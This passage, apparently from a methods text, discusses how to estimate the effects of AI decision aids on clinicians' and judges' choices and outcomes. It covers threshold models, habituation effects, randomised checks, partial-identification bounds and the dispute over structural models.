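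The second error can make a radiologist too confident. Suppose disease and no disease start out equally likely, and a shadow on the image raises the radiologist's odds of disease to 4 to 1. The AI model's output is also 4 to 1, based on the same shadow. This adds no new information, but a radiologist who treats the two as independent multiplies them and arrives at 16 to 1. If the model's output had been based on something else, 16 to 1 could have been right. The appropriate response to the same output therefore depends on what the radiologist already knows, which the log rarely contains.

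If clinicians record a judgement before they see the output, an analyst can look for changes in ranking. Under a constant shift, all clinicians who see the same output should move in the same direction. If some become more confident of sepsis and others less, the output has changed more than the cut-off.

### Reliance that changes with use

People learn when to trust a tool, or stop paying attention to it, so its effect can change with use. Wang and Baiocchi split the effect of assistance into the immediate effect of having it for the first time and the habituation effect of having had it on every earlier case. Suppose that 10% of cases end badly without a model, 7% when clinicians first use it, and 9% once they are used to it. The immediate effect is −3 percentage points, the habituation effect is +2, and the total is −1. A threshold model fitted to the first month would describe only the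 immediate effect.

Wang and Baiocchi consider three patterns: automation bias, where people increasingly follow the model even when it is wrong; alert fatigue, where they increasingly ignore it; and calibration, where they gradually learn which outputs to trust. All three change the coefficient on the model's output, and the change can differ between cases.

An analyst can look for such changes by fitting the model separately for new and experienced users. But if everyone received the tool on the same day, experience increases with calendar time, and the analyst can't use the log to distinguish learning from a change in patients or staffing. Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial in which some decision-makers always have the tool, some never do, and others gain or lose it at staggered dates. They show that randomising case by case gives biased estimates under all three patterns, because a clinician's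 unassisted cases come after assisted ones.

Their framework assumes a fixed algorithm, but many deployed models are updated. An update changes the output equation and may leave clinicians with habits suited to the old version. Suppose an alert from the old version meant a 40% chance of sepsis, and one from the new version means 25%. Clinicians who don't know this will keep confirming alerts at the old rate for a while, and a model fitted across both versions would average two relationships. Replaying stored inputs, as in the theorem of Jin and Syrgkanis, shows what the new version would output, but not how clinicians will respond once they have learned how likely sepsis is when it alerts.

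### Checking predictions against randomised cases

A hospital could test the threshold model directly by hiding the AI model's output in a random subset of cases and fitting the equations to the rest of the log. It could then compare the predicted and actual differences in confirmations, treatment and deaths.

Small samples test predictions about choices much better than predictions about deaths. With 1,000 cases in each group, the 95% interval extends 3 percentage points either side of a confirmation rate of 60%, and 3.3 points either side of a difference in mortality when the death rate is 17%. If the true effect on mortality were zero, a model that predicted 3 fewer deaths per 100 would still pass more often than not. Distinguishing an effect of that size from zero four times in five would take about 2,500 cases per group. Passing the test also supports the model only for the change that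 the hospital randomised, so a model that correctly predicts the effect of hiding the output may still be wrong about a new alert cut-off.

*Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Utah with unusually complete data. The trial covered 9,855 cases and randomised whether judges received a risk score when making the first decision about bail. Judges decided from files, without a hearing, and the researchers obtained the materials the judges had seen, including the arresting officers' written accounts. Without the score, judges set cash bail in 52.7% of cases despite a recommendation for release, which they hadn't seen. With the score, they did so in 46.1%.

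Because the judges never met the defendants, the file contained almost everything about a case that could influence them. Imai and colleagues therefore assume that the decisions are unconfounded given everything in the file, and use a language model's internal representations to adjust for the written accounts. That adjustment could miss a detail that mattered to a judge, but the unobserved part of the decision in the threshold model should still mostly reflect the judge's habits rather than the defendant's hidden severity. Data this complete also make the threshold model less necessary, because an analyst who has everything the decision-maker saw can adjust for it directly.

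Randomisation can also answer some questions without a model of choice. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* compares human decisions with and without AI recommendations by randomising whether people see them, and doesn't assume a common ranking. It can only bound some of the comparisons with an AI system that decides alone.

### Keeping the thresholds and dropping the distribution

An analyst who accepts the thresholds but not the normal distribution can still narrow the range of possible effects. In 2011, Azeem Shaikh and Edward Vytlacil derived bounds for a model in which thresholds determine both the exposure and a yes-or-no outcome, and the unobserved terms can have any joint distribution.

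In the outage example, mortality was 18% while the model was down and 16% while it was up. The outcome equation shifts every patient's score by the same amount under exposure, so exposure can't save some patients and kill others. Since the model's availability reduced deaths, using it can't have harmed anybody. Of the 300 patients on whom staff didn't use it, 60 died, so at most 60 would have died with it. If everyone were exposed, total deaths would be between 100 and 160 per 1,000, compared with 180 if nobody were.

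| Assumptions | Average effect on all patients, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The outage is a valid instrument | −8 to +22 |
| Use and death also follow thresholds | −8 to −2 |
| The unobserved terms are also jointly normal | About −3 |

Most of the narrowing comes from the thresholds rather than the normal curve. The threshold for death is a version of the "never harms" assumption, which is usually false when advice can be wrong, except that here the analyst infers the direction of the effect from the data. That inference has to be reliable, but with 1,000 patients in each period, the 2-point difference in mortality could easily be due to chance. The analyst then has to allow for an effect in either direction, and the range widens again to −8 to +22.

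Magne Mogstad, Andres Santos and Alexander Torgovitsky proposed a more flexible method in 2018. It keeps the common ranking for the choice but requires no threshold for the outcome, and it searches for the smallest and largest effects of a stated policy that fit the data. The analyst can then add assumptions about how the effect changes along the ranking.

Deaths per 1,000 patients at the hospital fell from 180 to 176 and then 174 as the confirmation rate rose from 50% to 60% and then 70%. The hospital is now considering a rate of 80%. If 60 of the 300 patients left unconfirmed at 70% die, confirming another 100 of them could prevent up to 60 deaths or cause up to 100. If the benefit never grows as clinicians move on to patients they are more reluctant to confirm, the increase prevents at most 2 deaths, because the previous 100 confirmations prevented 2. If confirmation also does no harm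 on average at any rank, the range is 0 to 2 deaths prevented. When no pattern of effects fits both the data and the assumptions, the search finds no solution, and the analyst learns that something in the model is wrong.

### The dispute over structural models

Economists call equations like these structural because they are meant to describe how people decide and to still hold when a policy changes. Defenders of structural models point out that organisations often have to choose among policies nobody has tried. For example, a hospital might want to know what would happen if a second clinician reviewed every dismissed alert. No instrument in its log produces that change, but an analyst with a model of dismissal can simulate it. Chan and colleagues used their model this way and found that making radiologists diagnose at the same rate could do harm, while improving their skill would bring larger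 gains.

Defenders also like that the equations make the model's assumptions explicit. Someone who divides a difference in deaths by a difference in confirmations also assumes a common ranking, perhaps without noticing. When the assumption is written down, a nurse can object that frail patients get slower confirmations, and the analyst can change the model.

Manski objects that stating an assumption doesn't make it credible. He argues that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger, and that researchers too often present figures whose precision comes from assumptions few people would accept. Freedman and Sekhon warn more specifically that the conditions under which the data identify the probit's parameters are delicate.

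The strongest argument for structural models is that they can simulate a new policy. For AI tools, that simulation relies on the models' weakest assumption, which is that people will behave the same way under the new policy. A lower alert cut-off produces more false alarms, which may teach clinicians to ignore alerts, and a compulsory second review may make the first reader less careful. A structural model can include such responses only if the log or an experiment contains evidence about them.

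Both sides can accept a report that gives the bounds first and then the threshold model's estimate, as in the outage table. A reader who rejects the normal curve can use the bounds of −8 to −2, and one who thinks the AI model helps some patients and harms others can use −8 to +22. The dispute doesn't matter if the hospital would make the same decision at every value in the wider range, but a decision that depends on the estimate of −3 relies on the normal curve being right.

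### Conditions for a credible specification

A threshold model of the joint choice deserves some trust if it meets these conditions:

- The log records use and acceptance separately.
- Each decision has its own instrument, preferably one that the organisation randomised, and the instruments move the decisions across the range that the proposed policy would cover.
- The comparisons of exposure and outcome hold in the whole log and within groups of cases, and the samples are large enough to have revealed a serious violation.
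- Clinicians who accept advice equally often have similar results on comparable cases.
- The estimates are similar for new and experienced users and for each version of the AI model, or the equations allow for the differences.
- Changing the error distribution doesn't change the decision.
- The fitted model predicts choices and outcomes in randomised cases that the analyst held back, with an interval narrow enough for it to have failed.
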